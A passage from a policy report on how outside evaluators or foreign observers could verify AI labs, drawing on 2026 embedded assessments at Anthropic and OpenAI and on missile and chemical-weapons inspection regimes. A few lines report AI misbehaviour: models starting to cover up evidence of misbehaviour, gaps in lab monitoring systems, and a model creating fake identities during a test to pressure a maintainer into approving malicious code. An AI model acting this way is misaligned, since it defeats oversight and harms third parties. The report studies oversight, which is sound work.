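OpenAI replied to such criticism by saying that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. By 4 December, however, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. The limits might prevent Apollo from determining whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would catch them if they did.

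### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest account of what embedded evaluators can find out. METR wanted to know how much Anthropic's AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors. A rival government would want to know this too, because automated research could make a breakout faster.

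METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held around fifteen interviews and saw internal figures on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), reinforcement learning, computing power, headcount and employees' use of AI, as well as forecasts of a future model's performance. METR took no money from Anthropic but used its models for free, mostly to analyse data. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, although Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR received more access than it had expected. METR neither requested nor received permission to try Anthropic's unreleased models itself.

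METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. The evidence METR could publish comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, these scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

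When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The benchmarks are also becoming too easy to separate the best models well, and progress on well-specified tasks may not bring equal progress on messier ones.

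METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR calls this estimate substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, though some researchers described "signs of life".

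METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Inspectors who only counted chips would therefore probably have missed it. This finding is the strongest evidence in METR's assessment for putting people inside the labs.

The residents also learned how far a company's private view can differ from its public one. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, and it added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that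 the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading the November assessment, Cotra went further and judged that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" line in its policy.

#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions and a list of what was missing, which includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

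Much of the missing evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore cannot tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusions from it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suspects METR has a stronger case than it could publish, and would like Congress to obtain the full report.

The redactions kept this evidence from the public but not from METR. A rival government's observers would presumably send their findings home without letting the company edit them. But Anthropic's reason for the redactions would be an even stronger reason to withhold the evidence from those observers, because their country's developers are among those it could accelerate. If a third party such as METR went in their place, the rival government might receive little more than an estimate of two, with a range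 from 1.3 to 3, and have to take the rest on trust.

### What a resident can see

A resident can fairly easily see how much computing power a company uses if the company opens its records. METR followed training compute at Anthropic well enough to be confident about the cause of the acceleration. It is harder to see what the company uses its compute for. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. An observer would ask for this breakdown among the first things under an agreement that restricted capabilities research and allowed safety research.

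A resident can also follow a training run closely once the company has pointed it out. In METR's assessment at OpenAI, the evaluators can sample checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages, and read records of how the model behaved during training. They can choose what to search for and which experiments to run. But they have access to only one run, which OpenAI describes as its largest reinforcement learning run to date, and METR could not confirm this from that run alone.

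Outside evaluators can see unreleased models mainly with the company's help. Anthropic gave METR the models' benchmark scores and the dates when most employees could start using them. The dates let METR place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones, which made the acceleration easier to see. Transluce should be able to go further by testing at least one of OpenAI's internal-only models and reading its raw reasoning, but it may not publish results about such models. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An observer who accepted these terms could not report on the models that a rival worries about most.

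#### What employees think

Interviews are useful partly because employees know what an outsider has failed to ask about. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She complained that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to staff, and that none could read Slack, the staff's internal messaging system.

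Apollo's terms show how closely a company can manage these conversations. OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees the assessors may speak to, and the assessors can ask to speak to others. If anyone not on the list approaches them, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, but it can say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential to the deal.

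Some employees may not want to talk. On 9 October OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

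The two accounts are partly compatible, because someone whose job includes briefing evaluators could still tell them more than company policy allows. But employees who are unsure where the limit lies have a good reason to say very little. They would have a stronger reason with a foreign observer, because telling a Chinese official too much could lead to an espionage charge, rather than the dismissal they might face for telling METR too much.

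#### Agents and hidden projects

Thousands of AI agents leave far more records than people can read, so a resident would need AI tools to search them, as inspectors would under Whole-Lab Inspection. Such tools were often unreliable during the investigation at OpenAI. The company's monitoring system is the obvious place to start, since it is supposed to pick out the behaviour that matters, but an observer who depends on it will miss most of what it misses. Both monitoring systems that outsiders tested in 2026 had gaps, and METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

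Projects at undeclared sites are the hardest to detect. The published terms of the 2026 assessments cover particular models, systems and records within one company, and do not provide for searches elsewhere. A resident observer might notice computing bills that didn't match the declared runs, but would need fuller records than METR is known to have had. This check would also fail if the secret project had its own chips from the start.

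### Seven design questions from GovAI

Charnock and colleagues published their paper in September, after the first visits but before the October and November agreements. They define employee-like access as access comparable to that of company staff who do similar risk assessments, or of the company's senior alignment researchers. They ask seven questions about how to arrange an assessment and recommend the following answers.

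| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Monitoring of internal agents; security controls and permissions for agents; model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
| How to gather information | Systems, staff, documents | All of them, with reasons for any refusal |
| How long to stay | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| When to assess | When the developer chooses; periodically; after certain events; unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
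| On what terms | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protections | Agree all of these in advance |
| What to publish | Nothing; a statement that the review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions |
| Where to take serious concerns | Nowhere formal; a senior safety employee; an independent body such as the board; a government body | The senior employee, then the board, and eventually government if others fail to act |

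The OpenAI pilots are shorter than these recommendations call for, with Apollo staying for four months and Transluce for six weeks. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is meant to be ongoing, but the November assessment only partly meets GovAI's rule on publication. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to say whether a redaction matters to their conclusions, which METR did. They also want the developer's right to redact to be narrow, but here it covers any non-public information.

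The answer to the last question would change most if the observer were foreign. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee. An observer from a rival state would be there entirely to report to a government outside the host country, and GovAI's ladder has no step for that. The agreement between the two states would have to specify what the observer could report home before the company had a chance to respond, and how quickly.

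Some of the paper's other suggestions would apply more easily to foreign observers. Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site can make assessments more secure, because evaluators can examine sensitive systems without anything leaving the building. They concede that on-site evaluators are likely to come across secrets unrelated to their task, and suggest that companies supervise evaluators, keep them away from unrelated work, limit what they can take out, and require a cooling-off period before they take certain jobs. With a foreign observer, these measures would protect model weights better than methods. A cooling-off period, for instance, would do little to restrain an observer who already works for the rival government.

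Charnock and colleagues mention that embedded assessments could one day check compliance with commitments to slow down, but leave the details for later. Evaluators have not tried this in any of the 2026 assessments.

### Are the evaluators independent?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

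Gyges also doubts METR's financial independence. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, credits for using their models that may be worth millions of dollars. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving funded. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president.

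METR's small size is another problem, since it has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. Gyges points out that Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes, while a bank cannot opt out of supervision required by law.

Anthropic's October announcement sets out conditions that partly address these concerns. Evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, or depend on it for money or operations. METR seems able to meet the financial condition, as it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August and could probably manage without free tokens. However, these conditions do not address friendships between evaluators and company staff.

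METR's conduct in the November assessment is a better reply. It disclosed that a team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. It told readers how much of the best evidence Anthropic had removed, and in the companion review it said that Anthropic's models might have crossed a threshold that the company had not reported them crossing. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please its host could have put all of this more gently. But METR also warned that being willing to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, which is close to what Gyges says about removal.

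Observers from a rival state would not have the same friends at the lab, at least at first, and their home country would pay them. They would be as easy to remove as METR unless the agreement deterred removal. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR could do little except tell the public. A rival state that lost its observers could retaliate, so the host would have more to consider before expelling them.

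### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, has already tested models from two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. In December 2026 it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had broken into the simulated company network in every run they completed. The institute tested the models with their safeguards off, which ordinary customers cannot do, and concluded that the results supported the "Critical" rating for cyber risk in OpenAI's own safety framework.

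The institute has access to models but not to the laboratory. Its tests can show what a model does without restraints, but not what the company is training next or how the company's own agents behave. The tests can also affect people outside the lab. Bot Mutiny, citing Anthropic's account, reported that during one of the institute's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute says it has found no evidence of real-world harm.

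British testing at least shows that an American company will let a foreign government examine its models' most dangerous capabilities and publish the findings. But Britain is a close ally. A Chinese institute that asked for the same model with its safeguards off would almost certainly be refused, because it would give a rival a powerful weapon.

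## Missile inspectors living at Votkinsk and Magna, 1988 to 2001

The United States and its main rival, the Soviet Union, once let each other's inspectors keep a permanent watch on one of their missile plants. Both governments could accept this because the inspectors stayed outside the gate. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, required the two countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and never to build more. It allowed each country to keep up to 30 resident inspectors at the other's plant from July 1988, for up to 13 years.

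### Why Votkinsk and Magna

The Americans went to the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, in a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow. Workers there had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and were still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that it allowed. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from the history of the US On-Site Inspection Agency, describes two missiles with similar-looking first stages that travelled in similar canisters and railcars. But the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long, compared with 3.07 metres for the SS-25's. To be sure that no SS-20 was leaving in an SS-25 canister, the inspectors had to be able to detect a 20-centimetre difference inside a closed container.

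The American counterpart was Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile until 1987. The United States was not building a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the Soviets had less to check. They were given a plant to watch mainly because the Americans had one. If, at any time after the treaty's second year, the Soviet Union went 12 months without assembling lookalike missiles, both countries would lose their resident inspectors.

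| | Votkinsk | Magna |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | American | Soviet |
| Banned product | SS-20 missile | Pershing II rocket motor |
| What the plant still made | SS-25 missiles | Other rocket motors |
| What inspectors looked for | A second stage 2.87 metres long | A load at least as big as a Pershing II first stage, 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across |
| Main tools | Infrared sensors, cameras and, from 1990, an X-ray machine | At first, a measuring tape and a fixed rod |

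### What the inspectors could do

The host had to use a single portal for every outgoing load big enough to hold a banned missile. The plant could have at most two other exits, which the inspectors could fit with sensors. The inspectors could also patrol the fence, and aircraft could land inside it only in an emergency.

The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, set the rules at the portal. Before each large, heavy load arrived, the host had to declare it and say whether it contained a missile. Inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle leaving the plant, but had to let it go if it was too small or too light to hold a missile. If the load was a missile, they could measure the canister and take an image of its contents. Eight times a year they could look inside an opened canister, but the missile stayed in it. They could not enter the plant,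 so they learned very little about how the Soviets made missiles.

Someone from each side signed every measurement. The inspectors wrote a factual report each month, and both governments kept a copy. The host could add comments but could not delete anything, whereas Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. But the inspectors could not disclose their findings without their own government's permission, so the public learned less from them than from METR.

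Inspectors had to be citizens of the country that sent them. The host had 20 days to reject anyone on the proposed list. It could later have an inspector removed if it determined that the person had broken the inspection rules or committed a crime, and the other side could then propose a replacement. The proposal for Whole-Lab Inspection leaves open what a host can do about an inspector it suspects of spying. The missile inspection rules offer a sensible answer, because they let the host remove that person without ending the inspections. A host could abuse this power by rejecting one inspector after another, but the other side could do the same at its own plant.

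The resident inspectors had much the same immunity from prosecution as diplomats, and the host country could not search their living quarters or papers. It did examine their equipment at entry to the country. The inspectors could telephone their embassy at any time, but over lines the host provided.

#### Life at the gate

The Americans at Votkinsk lived in three dormitories next to the plant. Twenty-three of them worked for a contractor, Hughes Technical Services Company, which sent technicians, engineers, linguists and chefs. In a letter that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, Phyllis Sanders, the team's nurse from 1991, described 12-hour shifts in a small metal building and a living area of about 2.5 acres. The protocol allowed leisure trips within 50 kilometres if the escorts agreed. The Americans had to ask a day ahead to leave the compound, the hosts often refused, and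 escorts came on every outing.

The Soviet inspectors in Utah lived in an apartment complex about eight miles from the plant they monitored. They had more traffic to deal with than the Americans at Votkinsk, since 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week, according to the history on the Federation of American Scientists site. Local people invited the inspectors to speak at clubs and attend sports events, and American escorts drove them there, but the rules did not allow visits to private homes.

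The two sides still became close. *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (Lifflander, 2012), written by a former American inspector, reports at least half a dozen marriages from relationships that began at Votkinsk, where the Soviet Defence Ministry had hired young female linguists to work with a mostly male American team. METR's critics worry about friendships with AI company staff, and marriage is a stronger tie. It probably mattered less at Votkinsk than it would in a lab, because judging whether a line of research is dangerous leaves far more room for favouritism than recording the length of a canister with a colleague present.

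### The CargoScan dispute

The Americans' most important tool was CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough for a railcar, which could measure a missile's second stage through its canister. According to the history on the Federation of American Scientists site, Soviet officials had to approve the technical documents and operating procedures before anyone could use it. The inspectors therefore spent about 20 months without the only instrument that could routinely tell the two missiles apart, relying instead on outside measurements and occasional looks inside an open canister.

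In February 1990 the Americans declared the X-ray machine ready, but the Soviets disagreed. According to *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (Lifflander, 2015), they worried about what the X-rays would do to the missile's solid fuel and which details of its design the images might reveal. On 1 March a railcar with a missile came out of the plant, and the American commander asked to scan it. Neither side would give way, so they moved the car into a building in the American compound and watched it together for more than a week. The Soviet guards put their rifles on the floor and threw a foam football around with the inspectors. The plant's managers were less relaxed, because the Defence Ministry was going to fine them for late delivery. They estimated the fine at $27,000 and asked, half-jokingly, whether the Americans would help pay it.

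On 9 March the Soviets announced that the car would leave. The American commander used one of the year's eight chances to have a canister opened, and the inspectors saw three stages, which pointed to an SS-25. The car then left without a scan, and two more followed the same day. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both governments spent five days at Votkinsk agreeing on changes to the procedures, and by the end of the month the machine was scanning missiles. The Americans classed the incident as a treaty "ambiguity" rather than a violation, although their commander had declared that the Soviets were denying the United States its rights.

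The inspectors had a fallback when the machine was unavailable, and they knew that exactly three missiles had left without a scan. Even if all three had been SS-20s, they would have made little difference to the balance of power. The governments could therefore take a few weeks to settle the matter.

Waiting would cost more in AI. Stopping a training run on 100,000 chips for nine days would idle about $43 million worth of computing time, assuming $2 per chip per hour. If the run continued during the dispute, the company might finish the forbidden model before the experts arrived. An AI treaty would need to settle in advance whether a disputed run stops and who pays for the delay.

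### From START to no inspectors

The Soviet, later Russian, inspectors left Magna in 2001, when their 13 years were up. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, which limited long-range missiles, and now counted permitted missiles as well as looking for forbidden ones. The missiles moved around on trucks. Brookings describes this as good for stability, because an enemy could not easily target them, but bad for arms control, because they were hard to count. The best place to count them was at a factory gate. Arms Control Wonk's *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility* (2009) gives the purpose as guarding against breakout, here the secret production of hard-to-find missiles. The count could also help inspectors elsewhere. A Russian article, in Watching America's *“Bulava” Was Left Unsupervised*, describes Americans recording a missile's serial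 number at Votkinsk and then asking to visit the military unit that was supposed to have it.

The last 20 American inspectors left on 4 December 2009, the day before START expired. AFP's *US, Russia uphold 'spirit' of expiring nuclear pact* (2009) cites reports that Washington had wanted them to stay and Moscow had refused. The Washington Times (2009) reported that Obama administration officials told Congress they were bound by a Bush-era deal that left out monitoring at Votkinsk. Paula DeSutter, who had handled verification under Bush, replied that it was only a proposal. She said it left out Votkinsk because the Bush team did not plan to limit the number of missiles, and that Obama, who did, could have added the inspectors back. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* attributes the end of the monitoring both to the Bush administration, which agreed to it, and to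 Russia, which then rebuffed American efforts to restore the monitoring.

Russia had a reasonable complaint. Its own inspectors had been gone from Utah for eight years, and the United States was no longer building new long-range missiles, so Russia would have been the only country with foreign inspectors at a missile plant. A plan to put observers only in the leading state's AI labs could face the same complaint. The leader might accept the arrangement for a while, but would probably want to end it at the first renewal.

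New START, which took effect in 2011, had no resident inspectors. Instead, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before new solid-fuelled missiles left a plant, and inspectors made short visits to bases. During the treaty's first 11 months the Americans made 16 such visits and the Russians 17, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. Linton Brooks, who had negotiated START, thought the loss of Votkinsk was tolerable. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes him as saying that the monitoring dated from a time when Americans feared a large hidden stock of spare missiles, and that the fear had proved unfounded. His view is partly hindsight, since the inspectors at Votkinsk gave Americans one reason to stop worrying. A Republican Senate aide objected that "you can't count mobile missiles from space."

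The visits did not last either. Both countries paused them in 2020 because of the pandemic. Ritter (2022), another former Votkinsk inspector, recounts that when the United States tried to resume them in 2022, Russia refused, saying that Washington was demanding access to Russian sites while denying Russians access to American ones. Russia suspended the whole treaty in 2023. According to NTI's *New START Treaty*, the United States responded by suspending inspections and withholding data about its forces. The response was proportionate, but it left both governments with less information than before.

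New START expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. There was still no dialogue when the six months ended, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). The American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from a Russian state outlet, but such a statement does not restore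 inspections.

### Is there a gate for AI?

Gate monitoring worked at Votkinsk because a missile is too big to hide in a van and has no military use until it leaves the factory. The inspectors could also tell a banned missile from a permitted one by its length, without learning how to build either. None of this is true of a trained model, which can start doing useful work, including research on its successor, in the building where the company trained it. Observers outside a lab would have to watch something else, and the main candidates are chips, electricity and network cables.

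Chips are the most like missiles, since they are physical objects that have to be delivered. Observers who watched what entered and left a data centre could work out the most computing power it could have. But an eight-chip server fits in the back of a car, so they would have to search almost every vehicle. Soviet inspectors at Magna could let through any vehicle too small for a rocket motor without a search. It would be easier to count chips as they left the factory, since TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, but most of its plants are in Taiwan, where resident Chinese inspectors would be very hard to accept. The count also wouldn't show what buyers did with their chips, or reveal faster progress of the kind METR found at Anthropic.

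Electricity is easy to measure from outside and gives away few secrets. It is a good way to check whether a supposedly idle site is running, but a poor way to find a forbidden training run at a busy one. Take the limit of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft treaty, and assume that an H100 chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice:

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds, or 1,000 chips for about 29 days

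If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the run would draw 1.4 megawatts. That is 1.4% of the power used by a 100-megawatt data centre, and a company could easily pass it off as ordinary work for customers.

Network cables may be the most promising equivalent of a factory gate. An inspector can measure how much data leaves a site without reading it, much as the Americans could weigh a canister without opening it. A tight limit on outgoing data, like the one in Plan A, would slow the theft of a model's weights but not of a training method. Monitoring the cables inside and between data centres could be more useful. Training one model on many chips usually requires far more traffic between them than answering customers' questions does. Inspectors could cap the traffic between groups of chips, so that the owner could serve customers but not combine the groups for a large training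 run.

A cap on communication between chips would separate permitted from forbidden activity without revealing the work itself, as the 20-centimetre difference did at Votkinsk. But researchers are already looking for ways to train models with less of this communication, and the two governments would have to negotiate a lower cap each time the researchers succeeded. Votkinsk did not have this problem, because the second stage of an SS-20 had a fixed length of 2.87 metres.

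## Chemical weapons inspectors in private industry

The missile inspectors watched the gates of two plants that made weapons for their governments. Observers at AI companies would have to go inside private firms. The closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, now has 193 member states, and bans making, holding or using chemical weapons. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, sends international staff into chemical companies that are not suspected of violations, because a plant that makes pesticides or plastics might also be able to make a weapon.

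### Declarations and routine visits

The treaty sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin and ricin, have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses. Industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities, including phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that is now used to make plastics. Sites that make other organic chemicals form a fourth group.

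Every year, governments declare which of their plants make or handle these chemicals above set amounts. OPCW inspectors visit some of the plants to check the declarations and make sure that nobody there is secretly making a Schedule 1 chemical. India's National Authority for the CWC, which deals with the inspectors, counted 383 such visits to the country by June 2024.

| Type of site | Sites open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2025 | Minimum notice | Normal limit on a visit | Facility agreement |
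|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 24 hours | No fixed limit | Required |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 49 | 48 hours | 96 hours | Required, unless the host and the OPCW agree to do without one |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 120 hours | 24 hours | Only if the host asks |
| Other chemical plants | 4,441 | 130 | 120 hours | 24 hours | Only if the host asks |

The site counts come from the OPCW's 2024 annual report (2025), and the inspection counts from its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). A facility agreement is a contract between the OPCW and the host government about a particular site. It sets in advance which areas inspectors can enter, which records they can read, how they take samples and where they keep confidential papers.

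At the 2025 rate, inspectors would visit a given Schedule 2 site about once every five years and any one of the other chemical plants about once every 34 years. The OPCW picks many of the sites at random, so a company cannot be sure of a long gap between visits. It carried out 241 industry inspections a year before the pandemic and 200 in each of 2024 and 2025, and plans 210 for 2026. The Director-General warned in March 2026 that travel costs and worsening security might prevent it from meeting that target.

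The inspections also take little labor. The 200 carried out in 2024 took 2,223 inspector-days, or about 11 each, whereas METR's assessment at Anthropic took roughly 140 working days. Inspectors had no remaining doubts about any plant's compliance, but after 108 of the inspections they recommended that the host add information to its declarations. Incorrect declarations also led them to make three visits to plants that did not qualify for inspection.

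Declarations of trade were much less accurate. Exporting and importing countries both report shipments of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, and the OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of the 807 larger transfers declared for 2023, or 70%. Most of these are probably bookkeeping errors, but they would make it hard to spot a real diversion. Choussat and Khoja's plan to find hidden AI projects by comparing chip sales with declared computing power could face the same problem, although chips should be easier to track because they can carry serial numbers.

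### What a company can hide

A visit begins with a briefing of up to three hours on the plant, its safety rules and the areas the company considers sensitive. The inspectors then choose what to look at. They can read relevant records and question employees, but a representative of the host government sits in and can object to a question as irrelevant. If the head of the team insists, the team gives the host government the question in writing. When inspectors want a photograph, someone from the host's side takes it and each side keeps a copy. Inspectors may not operate the plant themselves. These rules appear in the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

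At the fourth group of plants, the host can also use managed access, according to the treaty text on Acts Online. It may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit inspectors to a share of the buildings, which they choose, or, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to a sensitive area. The host must make every reasonable effort to show that what it hides is unrelated to any violation, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

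These measures suit a chemical plant because most of the evidence is in tanks and pipes, which an inspector can learn a lot from even with every computer switched off. At an AI lab, logging off the computers would hide almost everything the inspector came to see.

Sampling can protect secrets more precisely. Company or government staff normally take the sample while the inspectors watch, and the host can keep part of it. The inspectors analyse it on site if possible. Under managed access, the host can limit the analysis to checking for scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products. The inspectors then learn, for example, whether the plant has handled sarin, but not the recipe for its new pesticide. They identify chemicals with a database that covered 4,711 substances at the end of 2024. At least two approved laboratories must analyse any sample that has to be sent off site. Inspectors took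 samples on only six of the 200 industry visits in 2024, so they usually rely on what they can see and read.

Before leaving, the inspectors give the host their preliminary findings in writing, with a list of everything they are taking away, and both sides sign. The final report is confidential, and the host can attach comments.

#### Refusing an inspector

The OPCW sends each government a list of proposed inspectors, with their nationalities and qualifications. The government has 30 days to reject anyone on it and need not give a reason. It can later object to someone it has accepted, but the objection takes 30 days to come into effect. Once the government has received notice of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from that inspection's team. These rules prevent a host from delaying a particular visit by objecting to an inspector at the last minute. If a government rejects so many people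 that the OPCW cannot do its work, the Director-General can take the matter to the Executive Council, a committee of member states.

Only the government can object to an inspector, so a company that distrusts one has to persuade officials to act. An AI lab would probably want a more direct say, since its government may care more about preserving the treaty than about protecting one firm's training methods.

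### Protecting what inspectors learn

Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, inspectors may request only the information they need and may not record information unrelated to compliance that they come across by chance. Some sensitive plans and photographs stay locked up at the plant between visits. The OPCW classifies information that reaches The Hague, and staff can see it only if their work requires it. The OPCW also tries to store it in a form that does not directly identify the plant.

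Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave the job, and they have a separate duty, with no end date, not to disclose confidential information. They may not pass what they learn to any government, including their own. Member states receive each other's declarations and general reports on inspection results. A company can therefore admit an inspector from a rival country with some confidence, but the rival government has to trust the OPCW's conclusion. The inspectors at Votkinsk, by contrast, reported directly to the US government.

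The Director-General can discipline staff who break the rules and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. But the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff, so a company that lost a valuable process could not claim compensation from it. Few AI companies would accept this, because a leaked training method might be worth billions of dollars.

The best-known breach involved an internal engineering assessment from the OPCW's inquiry into a chlorine attack on Douma, in Syria, rather than trade secrets. The assessment became public in 2019, and the following year the OPCW announced that investigators had found two former inspectors in breach of their confidentiality obligations. The OPCW also recorded 10 errors by member states in handling confidential information in 2024, down from 25 the year before. The published record may be incomplete, because a company whose secrets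 leaked would often have reasons to keep quiet.

Outsiders have also tried to hack the OPCW. In 2018, the Dutch government announced it had expelled four Russian military intelligence officers who had targeted the organisation's wireless network from a car parked nearby. In the five months to March 2026, the OPCW blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails and an advanced malware campaign that could have exposed confidential information. An AI inspectorate holding secrets from several leading labs would attract at least as much attention. It would be safer if it left most of the evidence at the labs, as the OPCW does with some of its papers.

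### Residents at the destruction plants

The OPCW kept inspectors permanently on site where countries were destroying their chemical weapons. The inspectors worked in rotation while the plants were running, and also used cameras and other instruments. By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the elimination of all declared weapons in the most dangerous category, about 70,500 tonnes from eight countries. The annual report still calls one of the eight "a State Party" because that country asked to keep its name secret, although outside writers have long identified it as South Korea.

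Continuous presence made sense because someone could have diverted a truckload of nerve agent between two visits. The owners also had less to protect, since they were giving the weapons up and wanted credit for destroying them. Once the last American stocks were gone, the risk was much lower. The OPCW then needed only quarterly visits to the Blue Grass plant in Kentucky to check the disposal of leftover waste, the last in October 2025.

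Like a destruction plant, a frontier lab can change quickly between visits, but it has far more secrets to protect. Staffing would be less of a problem because there are only a few frontier labs, whereas the OPCW could not station people at 5,000 chemical sites. Its 2,223 inspector-days for industry in 2024 would be enough to keep six people on duty every day of the year, or three at each of two labs.

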